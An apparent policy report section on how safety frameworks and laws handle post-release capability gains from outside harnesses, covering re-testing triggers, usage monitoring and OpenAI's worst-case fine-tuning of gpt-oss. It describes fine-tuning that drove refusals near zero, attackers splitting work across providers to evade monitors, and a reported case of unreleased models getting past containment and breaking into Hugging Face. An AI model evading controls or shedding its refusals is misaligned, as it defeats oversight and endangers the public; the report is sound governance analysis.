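Anthropic's 2023 policy promised a sixfold safety buffer and tests every three months. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and had left basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting out of some tests. It considered the risk minimal in every case, but the omission of such basic techniques at a leading laboratory shows that a written standard isn't enough by itself to ensure thorough testing.

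In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because the science wasn't mature enough to support a specific size. It also began testing every six months instead of every three months, because three months had left too little time to improve the tests.

The May 2025 version was still fairly specific. Anthropic had to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's couldn't get dangerous results from the model. The researchers had to test it without its safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tune it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Anthropic also had to informally forecast how much better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing.

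Anthropic's rules covered models already on the market. They required another full assessment once six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no better way to measure the improvement. If the assessment showed that a model needed protection the company couldn't provide, even with temporary measures, Anthropic would withdraw the model.

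But Anthropic only had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible methods. This was a large exception, because the most worrying post-release gains are surprising by definition.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version in early December. Under this version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models. A harness released in spring could therefore appear in the summer report, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to run new tests for each report. Anthropic must produce extra analyses between reports only when it starts using or selling a much more capable or risky model, so an outsider's discovery wouldn't trigger one. The policy also contains no standard for elicitation, no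 forecast of later gains and no rule for withdrawing a model.

Hacking has also become less prominent in the policy. In the 2025 version, Anthropic set no threshold for hacking but promised to keep assessing it, including with tests before or after release. Version 3.4 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic does guard against misuse for hacking, as it did with Fable 5's classifiers, but the policy doesn't state what level of hacking ability would require more safeguards.

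Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because one company can't keep the overall risk low. It argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky pointed out that the company had always been free to revise its promises. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that replacing an unconditional policy with a conditional one was still a massive change.

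Anthropic's policy now requires the company to report regularly on its released models, but sets much weaker requirements for the tests behind those reports.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher standard for elicitation. Testers try to get as much out of a model as the attackers OpenAI worries about could. They use the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses and the best harnesses available at the time, and they add fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because elicitation keeps improving. It plans to watch for new techniques and reassess its tests as needed.

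This describes the problem well, but it leaves the response to OpenAI's judgement and sets no numerical buffer or deadline. In the first version of the framework, from 2023, OpenAI promised new tests each time effective compute doubled. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

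OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, calls the High threshold for hacking vague. It also notes that the threshold depends on automation, although AI could help human hackers enormously before it automated their work. The critique considers misuse of hosted models a fairly small danger, since the developer can withdraw them once the misuse becomes clear.

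Whether a model reaches the Critical level can depend on its harness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore applies to a model together with its tools, and an outsider may build better tools than the ones OpenAI tried.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mostly concern training and testing inside the company, where models had got past the controls meant to contain them. They would do little about harnesses that outsiders build for released models.

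Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests. The company sets an alert level below each dangerous level of ability to leave a safety buffer. Testers give the model harnesses and other aids that outsiders are likely to build. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions replaced those intervals with regular testing, plus more frequent tests or a lower alert level if progress made the buffer too small.

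| Framework | How hard testers must try | Allowance for later gains | What reopens an assessment | What earlier versions had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No set standard | None specified | A Risk Report every three to six months | A sixfold buffer, then forecasts; a six-month trigger for new tests; a withdrawal rule |
| OpenAI, version 2 | As hard as the expected attackers, with the best available harnesses | Scores count as lower bounds | New evidence or methods, at OpenAI's discretion | Tests at every doubling of effective compute |
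| Google DeepMind, version 3 | With harnesses that outsiders are likely to build | Alert levels below the dangerous ones | Regular tests and major gains in ability | Tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |

All three companies have moved from fixed numbers to judgement, which is defensible because nobody knows the right numbers. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company reassessed a model "as needed", as they could with a requirement to test it within three months.

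### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes how a company can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet their obligations.

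Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes adjusting inference compute, building harnesses and fine-tuning. Their testers must be as skilled at this as the attackers the signatories are worried about, and must test the model the way people are expected to use it, with the same tools. For example, a developer whose customers run a model in elaborate coding agents can't comply by testing it only in a chat window without tools.

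The code also calls for a safety margin. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment and for the possibility that the tests missed something. The code doesn't specify the margin's size, a weakness it shares with the companies' own frameworks.

After release, signatories have to keep collecting information about what the model can do and how people use it. Suggested sources include public leaderboards and code repositories, where outside harnesses usually appear first. A developer that ignored a widely discussed leaderboard result would have trouble claiming that it was monitoring its model properly.

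The company submits a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has seriously undermined that explanation. Extra tools, more inference compute and new uses of the model can all be grounds, as can any development suggesting that the original assessment was materially wrong, which plainly includes a harness built by someone outside the company.

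A developer that changes its own model must finish updating its report before customers get the new version, but it has a "reasonable" amount of time if it learns of a change made by others. Signatories must also revisit the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, so some older models that people still use don't have to meet its requirements until then.

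Serious incidents have stricter deadlines. A signatory has two days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But an incident means that harm has already happened, so discovering that a model is better at hacking than anyone thought doesn't count as one.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have the provider withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU, even if the developer hasn't reported the risk.

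### California, New York and the June 2 executive order

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they test for catastrophic risks and what would lead them to update their approach.

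The law sets no standard for elicitation and no date for new tests. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, but an outsider's harness does not trigger this requirement because it does not change the model. After release, the law therefore mostly requires a company to keep its own promises, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

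Some companies now keep their legal commitments in a document separate from their main safety framework. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to cover Californian and EU requirements, and notes in it that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A company can therefore make or drop a promise in its well-known policy without necessarily changing what a Californian court would hold it to.

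California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most misuse falls far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For example, a break-in that cost a hospital group $40 million wouldn't qualify.

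New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's SB 53. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee those developers. Like SB 53, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It requires faster reporting than SB 53 but does not require developers to look for new capability gains.

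President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 adds even fewer requirements after release. Its framework for testing advanced models is voluntary, and its clearinghouse is for software vulnerabilities. But ten days later the government used export controls against Fable 5, so it may still restrict a model after release.

### One harness under all these rules

Suppose a five-person firm in Lisbon publishes a harness in February 2027 that works with a large American developer's hosted model. Before release, the developer tested the model on simulated network attacks, and it completed 34% of them. The developer treats 50% as the threshold for stronger safeguards. With the firm's harness, the model completes 61%. Nobody has used the harness for a crime. The table shows who would have to act. Each company framework applies only if the developer is the company named.

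| Text | The firm | The developer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No duty | Covers the model in its next Risk Report, but has no hacking threshold to apply | Up to six months |
| OpenAI's framework | No duty | Reassesses the model and adds safeguards if it has crossed a threshold | None stated |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No duty | Tests the model again if it considers the gain important enough | None stated |
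| EU code of practice | No duty as a model provider | Reassesses the risk and updates its report | A reasonable time after learning of the harness |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No duty | Follows its own published framework | Whatever the framework promises |
| June 2 executive order | No duty | No binding duty | None |

The EU's rules for model providers don't apply to the firm, because its harness uses no training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold would be 10^26.

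Even if the firm had also fine-tuned the model, it would probably have stayed far below the limit. The methods surveyed by Davidson and colleagues typically required at most 1% of the training cost. At 1%, the firm would have used 3 × 10^24 operations, about 33 times too few to reach the limit. The test is a reasonable way to decide who has built what amounts to a new model, but a poor way to identify who has made a model more dangerous.

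The firm is still the provider of an AI system under the AI Act, which has separate rules for systems. The stricter ones apply mainly to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they probably wouldn't cover a general tool for finding software flaws. SB 53 doesn't cover the firm either, because it applies only to those who trained a model themselves using the required amount of compute.

So the developer has to act, but only once it knows about the harness. If the firm had sold the harness privately to a few customers instead of publishing it, the developer might never have found out. If the model had open weights, the developer would still have to update its EU report, but it couldn't add safeguards to copies people had already downloaded.

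If a criminal then used the harness to shut down a power grid, the EU code would require the developer to make its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved. The developer might also have to report to California and New York, depending on the damage. The firm that built the harness would have no similar duty under any of these texts, though it might face a lawsuit or a criminal investigation under ordinary law.

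### Whether harness builders should have duties

The best argument for giving builders a duty is that they learn of a capability gain first. The firm in Lisbon had the 61% result before anybody else and could have told the developer with a single email. With an open-weight model, the builder may also be the only person who can still limit the danger, by not publishing.

Goemans and colleagues recommend looking beyond the model to the systems built on it, the organisations that supply those systems and the cloud services that run them. They accept that some of these ideas may face insurmountable practical, legal or technical barriers, but want people to study them before they become urgent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to place security duties on developers, companies that host models, deployers (defined as organisations that offer models or AI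 applications to end users) and users. A company selling a harness as a product would count as a deployer, but a student who posted the code online probably wouldn't. The proposed duty is also to secure the systems each party controls, not to check whether a harness makes a model more dangerous.

The most obvious objection to requiring builders to test their harnesses is the number of builders. Every coding assistant is a harness, and so is a short script that lets a model check its own answers. If people published 100,000 harnesses a year, 20 of them dangerous, and every builder had to spend two days testing for danger, the testing would take about 900 years of full-time work. If the tests wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, the authorities would receive about 2,000 false alarms along with the 20 real cases. A government office could handle that many reports with a few staff. Most of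 the work would fall on the builders, nearly all of whom had made something harmless.

A duty to test would also favour large firms. Google could easily afford a $50,000 safety assessment, but the cost could stop a company as small as Poetiq. If the rules drove such companies away, developers would learn less about their own models, and the rules still wouldn't stop criminals.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this. It could cover only companies that sell harnesses for hacking or biology, and require them to tell the developer when their own tests show a large gain. These companies usually measure the gain anyway because they advertise it, so the rule would add little to their work. Hobbyists and makers of ordinary software would be exempt.

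The rule would still have gaps. A company could avoid reporting a gain by not measuring it or by describing its hacking tool as a general coding agent. Free software from hobbyists would fall outside the rule, however dangerous it was. Developers would have to find that software themselves, as signatories of the EU code of practice are already supposed to do. For open-weight models, the seller would also have to tell a government body that could warn possible victims.

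## Monitoring released models and testing them again

When a firm like the one in Lisbon publishes a harness, someone at the model's developer has to notice it, suspect that it matters and test the model again. Developers have four main ways to keep up with what a released model can do. They can watch public sources for new methods, repeat their safety tests, monitor how people use the model, and reserve the strongest abilities for verified users.

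### Watching public sources

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers follow leaderboards for AI agents, such as SWE-bench for software engineering and Cybench for hacking, as well as code repositories, research papers and social media. A small team could do this as follows:

1. Software collects new harnesses, prompts and training methods every day.
2. A researcher discards results that depend on leaked answers or on rules written for a single test.
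3. The team tries the remaining methods on a cheap, harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, such as finding planted bugs in a small program.
4. If a released model improves substantially, the team considers repeating the full safety tests.

The third step matters because a harness built for something harmless, such as Poetiq's puzzle solver, may also help with hacking.

This kind of monitoring misses anything people keep private. A company may also publish its harness's score but not the code, so the developer knows that a gain is possible but can't reproduce it without the company's help. Research papers are a particularly slow way to learn of new methods. *Frontier Lag* suggests that publication timing and limited API access may help explain why papers test models in outdated configurations.

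OpenAI has promised to watch for new elicitation techniques, and companies that signed the EU's code of practice have to keep gathering this kind of information, but it is hard to tell how thoroughly they do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only 25% for how it accounts for later enhancements, partly because the company didn't explain how a new technique would change its tests. OpenAI clearly follows at least one leaderboard, since it published an explanation of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. But that score made a current product look weak, and OpenAI would have much less commercial reason to investigate a harness that made one of its old models better at hacking.

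### Repeating the tests

A developer can repeat its tests on a schedule, after particular events, or both. Scheduled tests catch small improvements that add up slowly, but a harness that appears the day after a test may go untested for months. Events can trigger a faster response, as long as somebody notices them.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes that test reports state how long their results remain valid and that regulators define clear triggers for new tests. The essay is about future models that keep learning after release, and it treats a test of a model with fixed weights as valid until the next version. That seems too generous. Harnesses built by outsiders have added so much to the capabilities of unchanged models that an expiry date would make sense for tests of today's models too.

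Some researchers already test models every day. *GardenBench* (2026) describes a small, cheap set of tests that recorded a slight drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between July 26 and July 27. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The dates don't prove that the change caused the drop, but daily testing can plausibly catch such changes before a company announces them. It can't show what a new harness would add unless the tests include that harness.

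Dangerous-capability tests take more work. OpenAI has built automated ones that it can run more often, and it uses slower expert studies to check that they measure the right things. Government testers also do some of this work. AISI studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years, and its comparison of bare and outside harnesses on coding tasks is close to a good re-test.

The usual objection to repeated testing is its cost. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and soaring compute costs are making it harder for researchers to test leading models. Suppose a company has six models on the market and tries ten new harnesses a year on each, using three dangerous-capability tests. ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $20,000 at maximum effort. At that price per run, the company's 180 runs would cost $3.6 million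 a year. A leading developer could easily pay that, but it would probably have more trouble finding skilled people to adapt each harness and interpret the results.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that when testers retest a model, they can often reuse their tasks, reference answers and scoring methods, and need new evidence only for what has changed. It recommends more retesting when the stakes are high or when outsiders can't see what changed.

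### A trigger rule with numbers

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that financial institutions set a threshold in advance and re-evaluate the model they are using if public test results shift by more than that amount. The rule is meant to catch models that newer ones have overtaken, but a safety team could use a similar one.

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 60% on a hacking test. The model scored 45% at release, leaving a margin of 15 points. The developer decides to re-test whenever new public methods have raised scores on a related test by at least half the remaining margin, which is 7.5 points at first.

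Somebody then publishes a harness that adds 8 points on a test of software repair. If the hacking score rose by the same amount, it would be 53%, still well below the threshold. But the gain is more than 7.5 points, so a re-test is due.

The rule uses half the margin because the gain might be up to twice as large on the hacking test. If the harness raised the repair score from 70% to 78%, it fixed 8 of every 30 failures, or about 27%. The model fails 55% of the hacking tasks, so fixing the same share of those would raise the hacking score by almost 15 points, to 59.7%. If the repair score had instead gone from 20% to 28%, the harness would have fixed only a tenth of the failures, and the same calculation gives a hacking score of 50.5%.

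Even this depends on the harness working equally well on both kinds of task. A harness that relies on running a program's own tests might add nothing on a hacking task that has no tests.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) gives an idea of how uncertain such estimates are. It predicted new models' scores on some tests from their scores on others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the median error was 12.4 points with one known score, 7.5 with five and 1.3 with ten. Predicting the effect of a harness is a different problem, but an error of 12 points would be most of the developer's 15-point margin. A developer can therefore use a related test to help decide when to re-test, but not as a substitute for re-testing.

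Suppose the re-test, with the new harness, gives 51%. The margin is now 9 points, so a further gain of 4.5 points triggers another re-test. A month later, a new prompting method adds 5 points on the repair test. This is enough to trigger a re-test, though it wouldn't have been at release. The developer should test the prompt and the harness together, because they may fix the same failures or make each other more effective.

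If the prompting method had appeared before the developer finished the first re-test, the two gains would have added up to 13 points, giving a rough estimate of 58%. It would then be reasonable to restrict risky uses of the model until the developer had the results.

### Monitoring use

Monitoring can reveal methods that nobody has published. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can run classifiers that look for signs of malware or dangerous biology. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that after an alert, staff separate real incidents from approved security work and false alarms, pass serious cases to someone with the authority to act, and use the detector's mistakes to improve it.

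Providers can also look for unusual computing patterns, such as one customer running thousands of attempts on the same piece of code. Goemans and colleagues think this might work for misuse that needs a lot of inference compute, but they doubt that such use will stand out, since ordinary coding agents also use many tokens.

Anthropic's monitoring caught the 2025 spying campaign, and OpenAI announced on its *Security* news page in September 2026 that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. Each company chose to publicise its case, so the two cases don't show how much misuse goes undetected.

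False alarms are a serious problem because most users are harmless. If 100 of a provider's 10 million users are planning attacks, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1% of the alerts will be real. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore alerts.

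Goemans and colleagues think monitoring is most promising when providers combine several signals. Suppose the provider investigates only users who also show an unusual computing pattern, which 70% of the attackers and 1% of the harmless users do. It would then investigate 63 attackers and about 100 innocent people, which is manageable, but it would miss 37 attackers. The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent among harmless users, but they probably aren't, because a legitimate security researcher is likely to set off both.

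Those innocent people may have shared medical records, legal problems or their employer's secrets with the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest that cloud providers automate the monitoring and keep logs for inspection only when a highly accurate detector finds a particular kind of misuse. That would protect most users, but companies that rent hardware to run their own models often expect the cloud provider to see nothing. Monitoring these companies without reading their data would require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

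An attacker can also divide the work between companies. One model might map a network, another write the code and a third draft an email to trick an employee, and each provider would see only a harmless-looking part. The attacker might also wait weeks between steps. O'Brien and colleagues point to the organisations through which companies in other industries share information about cyberattacks, and AI developers could do something similar. But to connect the parts of one attack, providers would have to share details about particular users, which would further reduce those users' privacy.

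### Reserving the strongest access for verified users

*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported on September 1 that OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power. OpenAI considered Astra much better at hacking tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol and was being especially cautious after the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). In November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model for finding flaws and developing fixes (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*) and invited security teams to apply for it through a trusted-access programme. Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos.

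The company checks who an applicant is and why they need the model, then removes some safeguards for that customer. Fewer people can then use the strongest version to look for dangerous methods. Monitoring is also easier, because the company can compare each customer's activity with the work they said they would do.

Verifying a customer's identity does little to predict what they will do later, and a thief can use a verified customer's account. The South Korean company that worried US officials got access to Mythos through Anthropic's list of trusted organisations.

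A harness built by outsiders can narrow the gap between the public and restricted versions of a model, so the developer should include the public version in its re-tests and compare the two.

### What to do once a gain is confirmed

O'Brien and colleagues sort a developer's options into five groups, from blocking individual users to shutting the model down. The table shows how the main ones apply when a harness has made a hosted model dangerous.

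| Response | How it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block particular users | Stops known attackers | They can open new accounts or switch providers |
| Restrict access to approved customers | Keeps essential services running | Shuts out most harmless users |
| Limit requests per hour | Slows harnesses that make thousands of attempts | Attackers can spread requests over many accounts |
| Shorten the model's working memory or remove tools | Weakens agents that work for hours | A harness can supply its own memory and tools |
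| Add a classifier for dangerous output | Leaves most uses unaffected | Blocks some legitimate work and misses some attacks |
| Withdraw the model | Ends all use through the developer | Breaks customers' products |

In one of their invented scenarios of a post-release gain, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send per hour. Outsiders' agents, which used to stop a few minutes into each hour, become useful, and startups sell them widely. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding more tracking.

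The company in the scenario could act quickly because it had planned for such a case. O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who can restrict a model, including at night when senior managers are asleep. They also want contracts to allow sudden restrictions, and customers in sensitive fields to have a backup, such as an older model or human staff. Without these preparations, a developer may hesitate to withdraw a model because this would harm its customers and send many of them to a less careful competitor.

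All these measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because nobody could enforce most of the restrictions on downloaded copies. The developer of an open-weight model has to allow for later gains before publishing the weights.

### Testing gpt-oss before an irreversible release

In 2025, OpenAI tried to find out whether attackers could fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to the High danger level in the company's safety framework, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

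Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the experiment. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Then they did what that attacker might do, using OpenAI's own training methods:

1. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero.
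2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, put mistakes into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges, with a command line and hacking tools.

The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High level. The biology training helped a good deal, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

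Any improvement from the hacking training on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The trained model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising idea too early. Having it choose among several possible next actions hardly helped. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That might be practical for someone searching published code, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to avoid notice on a live network.

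OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model hadn't reached the High level, and the company released it. The test behind that conclusion was much more serious than checking whether the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues say developers had used such refusal checks to estimate the dangers of recent open-weight models.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted 9. METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six most urgent ones and only partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but didn't share them, even with METR. The review wasn't fully independent, since METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published text, although METR said its conclusions didn't change.

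The missing thresholds matter because METR described o3 as close to the High level. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o3, a moderate gain from a later method could have raised it to the High level, and outsiders can't tell how large a gain that would take.

Another weakness is that Wallace and colleagues used simple harnesses. They acknowledged that more elaborate ones might do better, for example by keeping track of progress and delegating work to several agents. A good harness could help with the failures they saw in the hacking tests. In 2026, Stanislav Fort's program helped the smaller gpt-oss model find a famous FreeBSD flaw with far fewer false alarms than before. Attacking a network takes much more than spotting a flaw, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's conclusion was wrong. But outsiders have kept improving what people can do with these weights, which OpenAI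 can't take back.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with existing open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored as well, or nearly as well, as gpt-oss had before the extra training. They warned against relying on that comparison alone, because if every new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release can look acceptable while the total danger grows.

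### Protecting society directly

Monitoring and retesting will miss some gains, because the model is open-weight, the harness is private or the attacker is careful. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend societal resilience, which means measures that help people withstand and recover from harm whichever model caused it. Wallace and colleagues, writing from a developer's perspective, expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level, and also call for more investment in defences against biological and cyber threats.

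Such measures can work without anyone knowing that a new method exists. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse to produce part of a dangerous virus whether the customer designed the order with a famous model, a secret harness or a textbook. Likewise, repairing a flaw in a hospital's software protects the hospital no matter which model an attacker might have used to find the flaw.

Resilience costs a lot and takes years to build, and some harms have no point where they can easily be stopped. Existing measures also leave gaps. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers with robust screening, but a private buyer can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders.
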